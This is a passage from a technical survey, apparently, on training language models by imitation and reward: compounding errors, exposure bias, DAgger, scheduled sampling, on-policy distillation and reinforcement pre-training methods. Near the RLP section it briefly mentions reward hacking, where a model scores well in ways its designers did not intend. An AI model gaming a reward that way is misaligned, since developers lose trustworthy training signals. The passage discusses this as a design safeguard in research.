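If C stays constant as texts get longer, errors are not amplified. With the log loss, however, C can grow in proportion to the text length H, even with unlimited data.

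For example, suppose a developer must choose between two models, and texts are 1,000 tokens long. Model A copies the writers perfectly except in one text in a thousand, say those in Latin, where it gives each actual token a hundredth of the right probability. This adds 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to its average loss per text. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere. The writers choose evenly between two words at every token, but Model B gives those words probabilities of 54% and 46%. This adds only about 3.2 nats, so the developer would pick Model B if choosing by log loss.

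Both penalties grow in proportion to length, so Model B has the lower log loss on short texts too, where its fault is hardly noticeable. The fault becomes obvious in long texts. If a 1,000-token text earned one point for containing Model B's overused word at most 520 times, the writers would earn the point about 90% of the time and Model B about 11%. Model A's texts would still follow the writers' distribution in 999 cases out of 1,000, at any length.

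The example also shows how strict the Hellinger distance is. Most readers would notice garbled Latin, but not that Model B uses one word slightly too often. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for pretraining.

Amplification is avoidable in principle. The ρ-estimator replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, so a few terrible predictions can't dominate the total. It compares candidate models on whole texts, and its C doesn't grow with H. But it has to search for a model that does well against every other candidate, which is impractical for a neural network.

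Changing the loss while keeping it a sum over tokens doesn't solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for every such method, C grows at least in proportion to H in some cases. However, their proof uses a class with separate parameters for each step, in which the best model's squared distance from the demonstrator is only 2^(−H). For 100 tokens that is about 10^(−30), so multiplying it by 100 would make no noticeable difference. The result for the ordinary log loss is more worrying because it doesn't depend on such tiny numbers.

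They also show that, for a simplified language model with fixed features, no efficient algorithm of any kind can make C grow more slowly than every power of H, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. This doesn't rule out growth like √H. With a vocabulary of two tokens, they reduce C to about H/K by learning K tokens as a block, but the computation required rises steeply with K. These worst-case results don't show how large C is for a real model trained on real text.

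### Measurements on GPT-2

Arora and colleagues tried to measure exposure bias directly. They gave the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of 20,000 passages from Wikipedia articles and had it continue each one up to 512 tokens. They used a second copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same collection of articles, as a stand-in for the articles' writers. At each position they computed the KL divergence from the stand-in's prediction to the model's, once on real prefixes and once on prefixes the model had written. The excess error is the percentage by which the total divergence on the model's own prefixes exceeds the total on real ones.

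The excess depended heavily on the method for picking tokens from the model's predictions. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and beam search tracks several likely continuations at once. The last column gives the paper's score for repeated four-token sequences, which was 0.03 for human text.

| Method | Excess error | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 0.90 |
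| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

In one example, greedy decoding kept repeating a sentence about a blockade. Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on real prefixes but only 0.40 with the average error on the model's own prefixes. A model can therefore have low perplexity and still write badly at length.

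The total error grew faster than length but stayed far below the worst case, although they describe the growth as almost quadratic. At 512 tokens, the upper limit H²ε corresponds to an excess of 51,100%, while the largest value they report in the comparison is 70%. Earlier errors made later ones somewhat worse but did not cause a collapse.

Two features of the design also make the numbers hard to interpret. Greedy decoding and beam search don't follow the policy that pretraining learned, because they favour its most likely continuations. Sampling at temperature 1 therefore gives the fairest measure of imitation. The stand-in for the writers is also a small language model, and it may be no better than the model being tested at continuing a strange prefix. Arora and colleagues cite He and colleagues (2019), who found that language models could recover from their own errors.

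In *Generalization in Generation*, Schmidt (2019) argues that "exposure bias" is a misleading name. Training on real prefixes follows from maximum likelihood and the chain rule. A flexible enough model trained this way can match the distribution of its training texts, and would then continue its own prefixes as well as it continues real ones. Schmidt concludes that the real problem is a failure to generalise, as judged by some standard other than likelihood.

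Schmidt imagines a model that writes two sentences missing from the test set, one sensible and one malformed. Both affect the test log-likelihood in the same way, because any probability the model gives to either is taken from the test sentences. On this view, developers should decide what counts as a good new sentence and use regularisation (ways of keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely) to encourage such sentences.

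Arora and colleagues reply that Schmidt neither analyses exposure bias formally nor links it to generalisation in experiments. Later theory partly supports Schmidt. Foster and colleagues show that training on real prefixes is enough when the model can represent the writers and has enough data. But Rohatgi and colleagues show that a misspecified model can go wrong even with unlimited data, so better generalisation from a limited sample wouldn't fix the problem. The finding about perplexity fits both views, since each implies that the log loss on real prefixes can fail to reflect faults in what the model writes.

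### When training doesn't teach the model to plan

So far we have assumed that the model has learned to predict each token fairly well, and asked whether its remaining errors grow. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict some tokens in the first place.

They test this with a puzzle in which several paths lead outwards from a starting point and one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists the links between points, then names the start and the goal. The correct answer lists, in order, the points along the path from the start to the goal. The puzzle is easy to solve backwards because only one path leads from the goal to the start.

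Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. After the first point on the right path, it can find each next point by looking up the link from the previous one, without using the goal's location. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. The cheat fails only at the first step away from the start, where the model has to choose an arm. Because the model has learned to predict the later tokens by copying links, those tokens no longer help it learn to make that choice.

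When such a model writes an answer by itself, it picks an arm more or less at random and follows it to the end. A transformer and Mamba, a different kind of network, both failed in this way on new puzzles of the same kind as those in training. Training the model to predict several future tokens without seeing the earlier part of the answer solved the problem in some settings.

The log loss has the right optimum despite this failure. With five arms, a model that guesses the first step has a loss there of ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, while one that plans has a loss of zero. But training doesn't find the planning model. Foster and colleagues' theorem isn't much help here because it assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss.

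Checking the output also helps less when the model hasn't learned which way to go. With five arms, a program could reject wrong answers and retry until the model guessed correctly. In a problem with many such choices, this would soon take too many attempts. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that writing a story needs similar planning, since an early sentence may have to prepare for the ending, but their evidence comes from the puzzle.

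### Evidence from long tasks

Recent measurements of AI agents test the decay argument at much greater lengths. The evaluation organisation METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the uncertainty on the second figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also find that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023.

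Time horizons measure human working time, not the number of tokens a model writes. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a long task. With ε = 0.001 and no recovery, its chance of success would be about 10^(−44). To succeed half the time, it would need an unrecoverable error rate of about seven per million tokens. Either serious mistakes are extremely rare or agents repair most of them. Agents that write software can run their code, read the error message and try again, so repair probably explains much of the low rate.

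We can also test whether the error rate is constant. If it were, success would fall exponentially with task length, and a model's horizon at 80% success would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of its horizon at 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A constant error rate would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, so the model failed more often on fairly short tasks than its 50% horizon would predict.

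OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the same pattern in its estimates of how often agents complete the company's own research tasks. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling the length doubled the opportunities for a fatal error, the success rate on the longer tasks would be 0.46², or 21%. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%, and the same calculation gives 5% for the longer tasks.

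Success would fall slowly as tasks get longer if some tasks were easy for an agent at any length and others were nearly impossible. OpenAI's figures support this explanation, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. The longer tasks may also have differed in kind from the shorter ones, so this is a rough check.

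Together, these measurements are strong evidence against the claim that writing one token at a time makes long tasks hopeless. The agents generate text autoregressively, but their success decays much more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts for ordinary-looking values of ε.

They are much weaker evidence about imitation, because developers also trained these models with rewards on text the models had written themselves, which gave them practice at continuing from their own mistakes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.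 This is what we would expect if rewards were responsible for much of the increase in the horizon, but judgement may also be harder to learn by any method. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give the same long tasks to a model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and the same chances to correct itself.

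## How to train a model on its own outputs while still imitating

A model can practise continuing from its own mistakes without any reward if something shows it what the demonstrator would have done in the same position. Imitation methods other than behavioural cloning differ mainly in where they get that information.

### Asking the demonstrator

The standard method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this procedure:

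1. Record the demonstrator and train a policy on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

Early policies may visit states that a better policy never would. The demonstrator can therefore take some of the actions at first, as long as its share falls towards zero.

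The guarantee for DAgger uses the error rate ε in the states that the learner itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Then

expected loss ≤ u × H × ε.

If a van can never get back onto the road, one mistake can add loss at all H steps, so u = H and the bound is H²ε, the same as for cloning. When a good driver could get back within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to H. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH. ε is small only if some policy available to the learner copies the demonstrator well in all the states collected.

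Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. A cloned policy kept falling off, and more laps of human driving didn't help because the laps were all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings had no examples of getting away from one, and the cloned policy often got stuck. With DAgger, the planner supplied the right buttons when Mario got stuck in early rounds, and later policies got free. These policies travelled about 3,000 units on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

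The third test was closer to language. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. It got 82% of letters right without using the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter (teacher forcing), and 85.5% with DAgger. Nobody had to question a demonstrator here, because the correct reading of a letter doesn't depend on what the program guessed for the one before.

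DAgger is hard to apply to ordinary text. Suppose a model in pretraining writes "the cat sat on the banana". DAgger needs to know what the author would write next, but the corpus only contains what authors wrote after "mat", "sofa" and "roof". The authors can't be asked, and no group of people could supply answers for trillions of tokens. Even the right answer is unclear, since an author who never meant to write "banana" might turn it into a joke or start a new sentence to correct it.

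### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to do without the demonstrator's answers. At each position in a training text, their program randomly either keeps the real token in the prefix or replaces it with one drawn from the model. The probability of replacement starts at zero and rises during training. The target is always the real next token.

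The method improved results on the tasks tested. On image captioning, it raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6, and it contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Replacing tokens with random words instead of the model's own gave 29.2, so part of the gain came from noise of any kind. Always feeding the model its own tokens during training lowered the score to 11.2.

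After the program replaces a word, the original next word can be the wrong target. Suppose half of the training texts are "New York" and half are "Hong Kong". The program takes a copy of "Hong Kong" and replaces the first word with "New". The target is still "Kong", so training makes "New Kong" more likely. If the program replaces the first word half of the time, the best prediction after "New" is "York" with probability 0.75 and "Kong" with probability 0.25. A quarter of the model's texts will then be nonsense, even with unlimited data.

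*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) proves that, for two-token texts in general, the optimum of scheduled sampling lies between a model that imitates the writers perfectly and one that ignores the prefix. Huszár suspects that the captioning system did well because training stopped before the model got near this optimum.

The objection is weaker when each input has only one correct output, as with the handwritten words, because the target is then right whatever the prefix contains. Bengio and colleagues also tested scheduled sampling on such a task, in which the model writes out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and accuracy (the F1 score) rose from 86.5 to 88.1. In web text, by contrast, the same prefix can have many correct continuations. Scheduled sampling is also slow, because each replacement depends on the tokens before it, so the program has to work through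 the text in order. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) notes that teacher forcing avoids this problem.

### A stronger model as the demonstrator

A second language model can supply target probabilities for a model's own outputs, which dead or absent authors can't. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response to a prompt, and a teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher needs only one pass over the finished text because it doesn't have to generate any.

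*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) presents training a student on its own outputs as imitation learning with an expert that the learner can query, and cites DAgger as the method it follows. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had between 77 and 800 million. On average, the improvement over the starting student was 2.1 times as large as with ordinary distillation on fixed texts for summarising, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic problems.

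Many later systems use the reverse KL divergence, from student to teacher. A program can estimate it by giving each token a that the student wrote the score

log π_teacher(a | s) − log π_student(a | s).

Suppose the student gave "banana" a probability of 0.1 and wrote it, while the teacher gives it 0.001. The score is ln(0.001/0.1), or about −4.6. If the student wrote "mat" with probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the score is about +0.34. The average of these scores is minus the KL divergence, and adding up the divergences over the student's own prefixes gives the divergence between whole texts. The same chain rule produced the pretraining loss, but here the two models' roles are exchanged, so the student supplies the texts and the teacher supplies the probabilities.

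Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the method with ordinary cloning on mathematics. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by cloning on 400,000 prompts with another model's answers, which brought it to 60% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts then raised this to 70%. By extrapolation, they estimate that cloning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation. They also quote the Qwen team's comparison, in which reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

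In another of the lab's examples, the student treated a question about how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misguided steps, but not to the wrong answer at the end, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. The scores measure how likely each token is given the preceding text, so once a mistake is well established, tokens that follow from it can score well. This suits training because the penalty falls near the decision that caused the error, but it also makes the scores a poor guide to whether a given token is true.

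### When a better teacher makes the student worse

On-policy distillation copies the teacher's behaviour, which may not include whatever makes the teacher score well. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* with JustRL-1.5B, a model made by applying reinforcement learning to an older model. When they trained JustRL as the student with the older model as its teacher, it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. They repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the older model's family, which scored slightly higher than JustRL, but the student still fell to about the same level as with the first teacher. A reward for correct answers would not have lowered the student's score in this way.

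Li, Zuo and colleagues also gave one student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two teachers of similar ability. It learned more from the teacher whose most likely tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. In two other comparisons, a larger teacher from the same training pipeline as the student helped only a little, and the same teacher after further reinforcement learning helped much more. They conclude that a useful teacher must write like the student and know something the student hasn't learned. When the styles are too far apart, it helps if the student first clones some of the teacher's texts.

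They also found that the teacher's scores become less reliable further into a response, and that training becomes unstable at late tokens first. This is a problem because a model's practice on its own mistakes should matter most in long texts.

A weak student causes a related problem. If its first few steps are very bad, the teacher spends the rest of the response giving feedback on text that is already beyond repair. Agarwal and colleagues assume a student that already writes adequate text, and they started from models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

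### DAgger for software agents

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues let the teacher take some of the turns. Their software agents get up to 100 turns per task, and at each turn a weighted coin flip determines whether the program carries out the student's command or the teacher's. The teacher generates a response at every turn, even when the student's command is used, and the student trains on those responses with the log loss. This needs only the teacher's text, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

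The teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 and 8 billion. Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks. In a second version, modelled on an older method called AggreVaTe, the student starts each task and the teacher finishes it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. The researchers could run 466 of them.

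| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| AggreVaTe style | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger style | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Cloning accounts for most of the improvement. For the smaller student, it added 11.7 points, and the DAgger version added another 4.4. The DAgger version led on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, but with 466 tasks each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so these leads are suggestive, not conclusive. On 100 tasks held back from the training collection, it led by one task for the smaller student and three for the larger. The reinforcement learning result is hard to compare with the rest because that run used only 293 training tasks.

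Other measurements fit the explanation that practice in the student's own states helped. The researchers had the 4-billion-parameter student attempt 100 tasks and measured its KL divergence from the teacher in the states it reached. With cloning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 even though the student was still training on good examples. With the DAgger version, it stayed near 0.10. Early in training, after about 3,000 samples each, the student trained with the DAgger version solved 20 of 100 SWE-bench tasks and the one trained with on-policy distillation solved 13. This supports the idea that the teacher's turns keep a weak student from wasting its practice.

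The method differs from the original DAgger in two ways. First, the teacher's share of the turns starts at 100% and never falls below 60%, so the student never trains on runs that are entirely its own. DAgger's original guarantee requires the teacher's share to shrink towards zero. We don't know whether a lower share would have worked better or brought back the problem of hopeless early turns. Second, the student makes three passes over each new batch, whereas the original retrains on everything collected so far.

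### Matching whole texts

Another family of methods needs only recorded demonstrations. These methods try to make the learner visit the same states as the demonstrator, rather than collecting the demonstrator's actions in the states the learner visits. Many of them infer a reward from the demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and train the policy on that reward.

Wulfmeier and colleagues write one version as a sum of two KL divergences, one between the states that the two policies reach and one between their actions in the demonstrator's states. The second is the cloning loss. For text, a state is a prefix, and by the chain rule the divergence between two distributions of prefixes is the sum of the divergences at all the earlier tokens. This version is therefore only the log loss with extra weight on early tokens, where errors affect more of the text. Other measures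 of difference lead to methods that differ more from cloning.

In adversarial imitation, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the model's outputs from the demonstrator's. The model is rewarded for outputs that the discriminator judges to be the demonstrator's. Suppose a model writes "mat", "sofa" and "roof" with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, while human writers use them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A perfect discriminator that sees equal numbers of texts from each source gives "mat" a 44% chance of being human, "sofa" 80% and "roof" 67%. Training shifts the model towards "sofa" and "roof" until every word has a 50% chance and earns the same reward.

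Huszár gave a reason to expect better text from adversarial training. Readers judge whether each sample looks natural and don't notice what the model never writes, but the log loss mainly penalises omissions. Adversarial training roughly minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between the forward and reverse KL divergences, so it puts more weight on avoiding nonsense than the log loss does.

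SeqGAN brought adversarial training to text in 2017, and a series of similar systems followed. According to Wulfmeier and colleagues, Caccia and colleagues later showed that these methods worked only at a sampling temperature of 1. That is a serious weakness, because a more complicated method also has to beat an ordinary language model sampled at its best temperature.

Training is also difficult. Wulfmeier and colleagues tried GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, and had to start from models already trained with the log loss. They stabilized training on T5 models but found this very hard with PaLM 2. For the smallest T5 model, each GAIL update took 451 milliseconds, compared with 189 for the log loss, not counting the time to generate text for the discriminator.

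### Letting the model delete

A van that drifts off centre can steer back, but a language model that writes "banana" by mistake can't delete it and can only add more text. In DAgger's terms, the cost u of a mistake may be large even if a perfect writer continues from there. Wulfmeier and colleagues think training on the model's own text improved accuracy so little in their experiments because there was no exact recovery to learn.

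SequenceMatch (Cundy and Ermon, 2024) changes the decision process by adding a backspace action that removes the last token. The model can write "the cat sat on the banana", delete the last word and write "mat". This takes two extra actions, and the deleted word doesn't appear in the final text. The process is no longer accretive, because a state can now recur. Published text contains no backspaces, so a model can't learn when to use one by cloning that text. SequenceMatch therefore has to train partly on text the model generates, which makes it slower than methods that use only existing text.

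### Likelihood plus a temporal-difference term

SequenceMatch uses an algorithm called inverse soft Q-learning. Wulfmeier and colleagues rearranged the same algorithm so that it needs no generated text at all. For each recorded token a, which takes the text from state s to state s′, their loss is

−log π(a | s) + λ × [log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]².

The first term is the ordinary log loss. The second is a temporal-difference term, which compares values at successive steps. V(s) is the log of the summed exponentials of the model's logits, and γ is a discount factor. Adding a constant to every logit changes V but not the probabilities, so the logits can encode a value as well as the model's predictions. When λ = 0, the method is plain behavioural cloning.

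The expression in square brackets is the reward one can compute from a model's logits, up to the choice of units and discount. The extra term keeps this reward close to zero on the demonstrations. If the reward were exactly zero and γ were 1, V(s) would equal the total log loss on the rest of the text. The model then has to forecast how predictable the remaining text will be, which lets later tokens influence earlier predictions.

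The cat example shows why the term also increases variety. If the last word is the final action and V = 0 afterwards, the best V(s) is the average log loss at that state, and the extra term becomes λ times the variance of log π over the words the writers used. This variance is zero if the model gives those words equal probabilities. With λ = 0.5, the optimum moves from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.54, 0.28 and 0.18, so the model no longer copies the writers exactly. It still gives "banana" no probability, whereas a simple entropy bonus would spread some over every token in the vocabulary. This may help explain why adding an entropy bonus to the log loss gave catastrophic results in some of the paper's summarising experiments.

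Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned a PaLM 2 model and T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarising, school mathematics problems and English-to-German translation. The new loss gave slightly better accuracy and text quality than the log loss, most clearly in mathematics, and noticeably more varied outputs. For PaLM 2, the advantage appeared at low temperatures, and the log loss was as good over part of the temperature range. Gains were larger with small datasets and long outputs. On the smallest summarising datasets, only the models trained with the log loss got worse as they overfitted.

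The version without generated text adds little time to each update. An update took 196 milliseconds instead of 189 for the smallest T5 model, and 1,355 instead of 1,031 for the largest. Mixing in the model's own text made the outputs considerably more varied but barely more accurate. It also made the implied reward more informative. On a summarising task, the reward's correlation with a standard quality score was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for a model trained by plain likelihood. For mathematics, the correlation was only 0.17.

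Wulfmeier and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the method could eventually extend to pretraining. In later work on inverse reinforcement learning for language models, Li, Xu and colleagues and Li, Vu and colleagues each tried to recover token rewards from models already trained with the log loss. Developers have adopted on-policy distillation to train a model on its own text. Li, Zuo and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models that use it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) covers its extension to several teachers at once, to interactive agents and to self-distillation.

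In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but it also sees extra information, such as a worked solution. This removes the need for a stronger model but brings back the problem of hidden information, because the student doesn't see what the teacher sees.

### What each method needs

| Method | Needed from the demonstrator | Text generated in training | Where it pays off |
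|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recordings | None | Pretraining, and a first stage for the other methods |
| Scheduled sampling | Recordings | Replacement tokens | Tasks with one correct output |
| DAgger | Answers in states the learner reaches | Whole episodes | Long tasks with a teacher on hand |
| On-policy distillation | Token probabilities in the student's states | Whole responses | Competent students with a compatible teacher |
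| Adversarial imitation | Recordings | Whole responses | No clear case for text so far |
| SequenceMatch | Recordings | Whole responses | Systems that can delete text |
| Inverse soft Q-learning without generation | Recordings | None | Fine-tuning on little data, or when variety matters |

Pretraining has only recorded text to learn from, so it can't use DAgger or on-policy distillation unless a teacher model replaces the authors. A developer who wants a small model can use a larger one as the teacher, but one who is building the strongest model yet has no stronger teacher to use.

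Generating text is also slow. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that generating a batch took 1.8 to 3.2 times as long as a log-loss update on a batch. The extra time would add up over trillions of tokens, and most of it would be wasted early in training, because a model with random parameters writes gibberish. Bengio and colleagues' captioning model did badly for this reason when it trained only on its own tokens.

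Inverse soft Q-learning without generation avoids both problems, so it is the most plausible alternative to the log loss for pretraining. But its reported benefits are greatest when data is scarce, and pretraining has plenty. The method also moves the optimum away from the writers' distribution, which is a drawback if the aim is to predict text as well as possible.

Cloning can also teach a model things it would never have written by itself. Zhao and colleagues make this point about learning from outside texts in general, and Thinking Machines Lab gives its own company documents as an example. A model that has never seen these documents can only guess at their contents, however large it is. Scoring its guesses one by one would teach it the contents very slowly, whereas the log loss directly raises the probability of the right words, even if the model had given them almost none. At the start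 of pretraining, nearly everything in the corpus is new to the model.

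## How to add a reward to training on ordinary text

Most authors leave out the reasoning behind what they write, so a model trained with the log loss has none to imitate. The model can try to supply the missing reasoning by writing a passage, called a chain of thought, before it predicts the next token. The corpus contains the real next token, so a program can score each chain of thought by how much it helps the model predict that token.

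### A point for a correct guess

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, give the model a point for guessing what comes next. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a prefix from a real text.
2. Have the model write eight responses, each a chain of thought that ends in a guess at the continuation.
3. Give a guess one point if it exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token, and zero otherwise.
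4. Use GRPO to make the responses that scored better than the others more likely.

A guess can run to several tokens, but a long correct guess earns no more than a single correct token.

Dong and colleagues started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason. Their corpus was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so the team used a smaller model to find the positions where the next token was uncertain, and trained only on those. Training ran for a thousand steps with 256 prefixes each, for a total of about 256,000 positions and two million responses. The table gives the percentage of correct next-token predictions on 200 other problems, at three levels of difficulty.

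| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no thought | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, with thoughts | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After training, with thoughts | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

The starting model predicted much worse when it reasoned first, so most of the rise from 3.3% to 45.1% comes from learning an unfamiliar task. The gain of 3 to 4 points over predicting without a chain of thought is more informative. It made the trained model as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter model that predicts directly, although the trained model has to generate a chain of thought for each prediction.

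The model also scored higher after later reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, reaching 58.3% against 52.7% for the starting model with the same later training. The test had only 200 questions, so this lead is only suggestive. Ordinary next-token training on the same corpus cut the starting model's score from 51.2% to 10.7%, perhaps because the published solutions contain none of the long reasoning that the model relied on.

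This is the fixed match reward, so a perfectly trained model would always guess "mat" in the cat example. The model learns both its thoughts and its guesses by trial and reward, with the authors' text as the answer key, and does not become a copy of the authors.

### A score for a useful thought

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the point with a graded score. If the model writes thought c after prefix s, and the real next token is x, the reward is

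r(c) = log p(x | s, c) − log p̄(x | s).

Here p is the model's prediction after the thought. The baseline p̄ comes from a second network, which predicts without a thought and whose parameters are a running average of the model's recent ones. Suppose the text continues with "mat" and the baseline gives it a probability of 0.5. A thought that raises the probability to 0.7 gets a reward of ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34, and one that lowers it to 0.4 gets about −0.22.

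The reward, averaged over what the writers might have written next, is the amount by which the thought lowers the log loss. Suppose the baseline gives "mat", "sofa" and "roof" a third each, so the loss is 1.10 nats. A thought that moves the prediction to the true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.80, for an average reward of 0.30. A thought that moves it to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 raises the loss to 1.40, for an average reward of −0.30. Under the match reward, this overconfident thought would average 0.69 points, more than the accurate thought's 0.54.

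The average reward also can't exceed the KL divergence from the writers' distribution to the baseline's. The model writes its thought from the prefix alone, so the thought adds no information about which word this particular writer chose. At best, it moves the prediction to the writers' distribution. If the baseline already matched that distribution, no thought could raise the average reward above zero. The best prediction is therefore still the corpus distribution, and the reward only teaches the model to get closer to it by thinking.

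Hatamizadeh and colleagues update the baseline slowly to discourage reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend. But in their published algorithm, the baseline appears to have no effect on training. The program samples several thoughts for the same prefix and compares each reward with the group's average. The baseline term is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels, and the updates depend only on which thoughts help most. For example, thoughts that give "mat" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 differ in reward by about 0.56 whatever the baseline is. Researchers can still use the baseline to see whether thinking helps at all.

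RLP changes the model only by making its thoughts more or less likely, with no log loss on the corpus tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a billion tokens of papers, textbooks and web pages. They also took a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model after 19.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, trained it with RLP on 250 million more tokens, and compared it with the same model after 20 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. The table gives average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks, before and after the models received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

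| Model | Before later stages | After later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, more ordinary training | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron 12B, ordinary training | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

RLP's lead narrows with later training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding. For the Nemotron model, the lead falls from 18.5 points to 2.8, and on one measure, the science average over four sampled attempts, the ordinary model finished ahead by 66.9 to 64.8. Even without RLP, the model seems to learn much of the same from later training. The remaining lead of about 3 points is still useful.

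RLP requires a lot of computation. In the recommended settings, the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so it may generate 33,000 tokens to learn from one token of text. The experiments therefore rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document. An ordinary training run with the same amount of computation tested whether the extra computation explained the gains. It trained on 6 billion tokens instead of 170 million and scored 38.0, against 43.4 for RLP. In a separate comparison with equal computation, Reinforcement Pre-Training scored 35.7 and RLP scored 42.9.

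RLP takes too much compute to use on every token of a pretraining corpus. Applying it to the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model could require generating about 5 × 10¹⁷ tokens. RLP makes more sense near the end of pretraining, once the model can write thoughts worth comparing.

### Thinking without writing

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, avoid written thoughts altogether. They use looped language models, which run the same layers several times before predicting a token. More passes give the model more computation, and the decision that earns a reward is when to stop. For stopping after pass k, the reward is

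log p_k(x | s) − log p̄(x | s) − λ(k − k₀),

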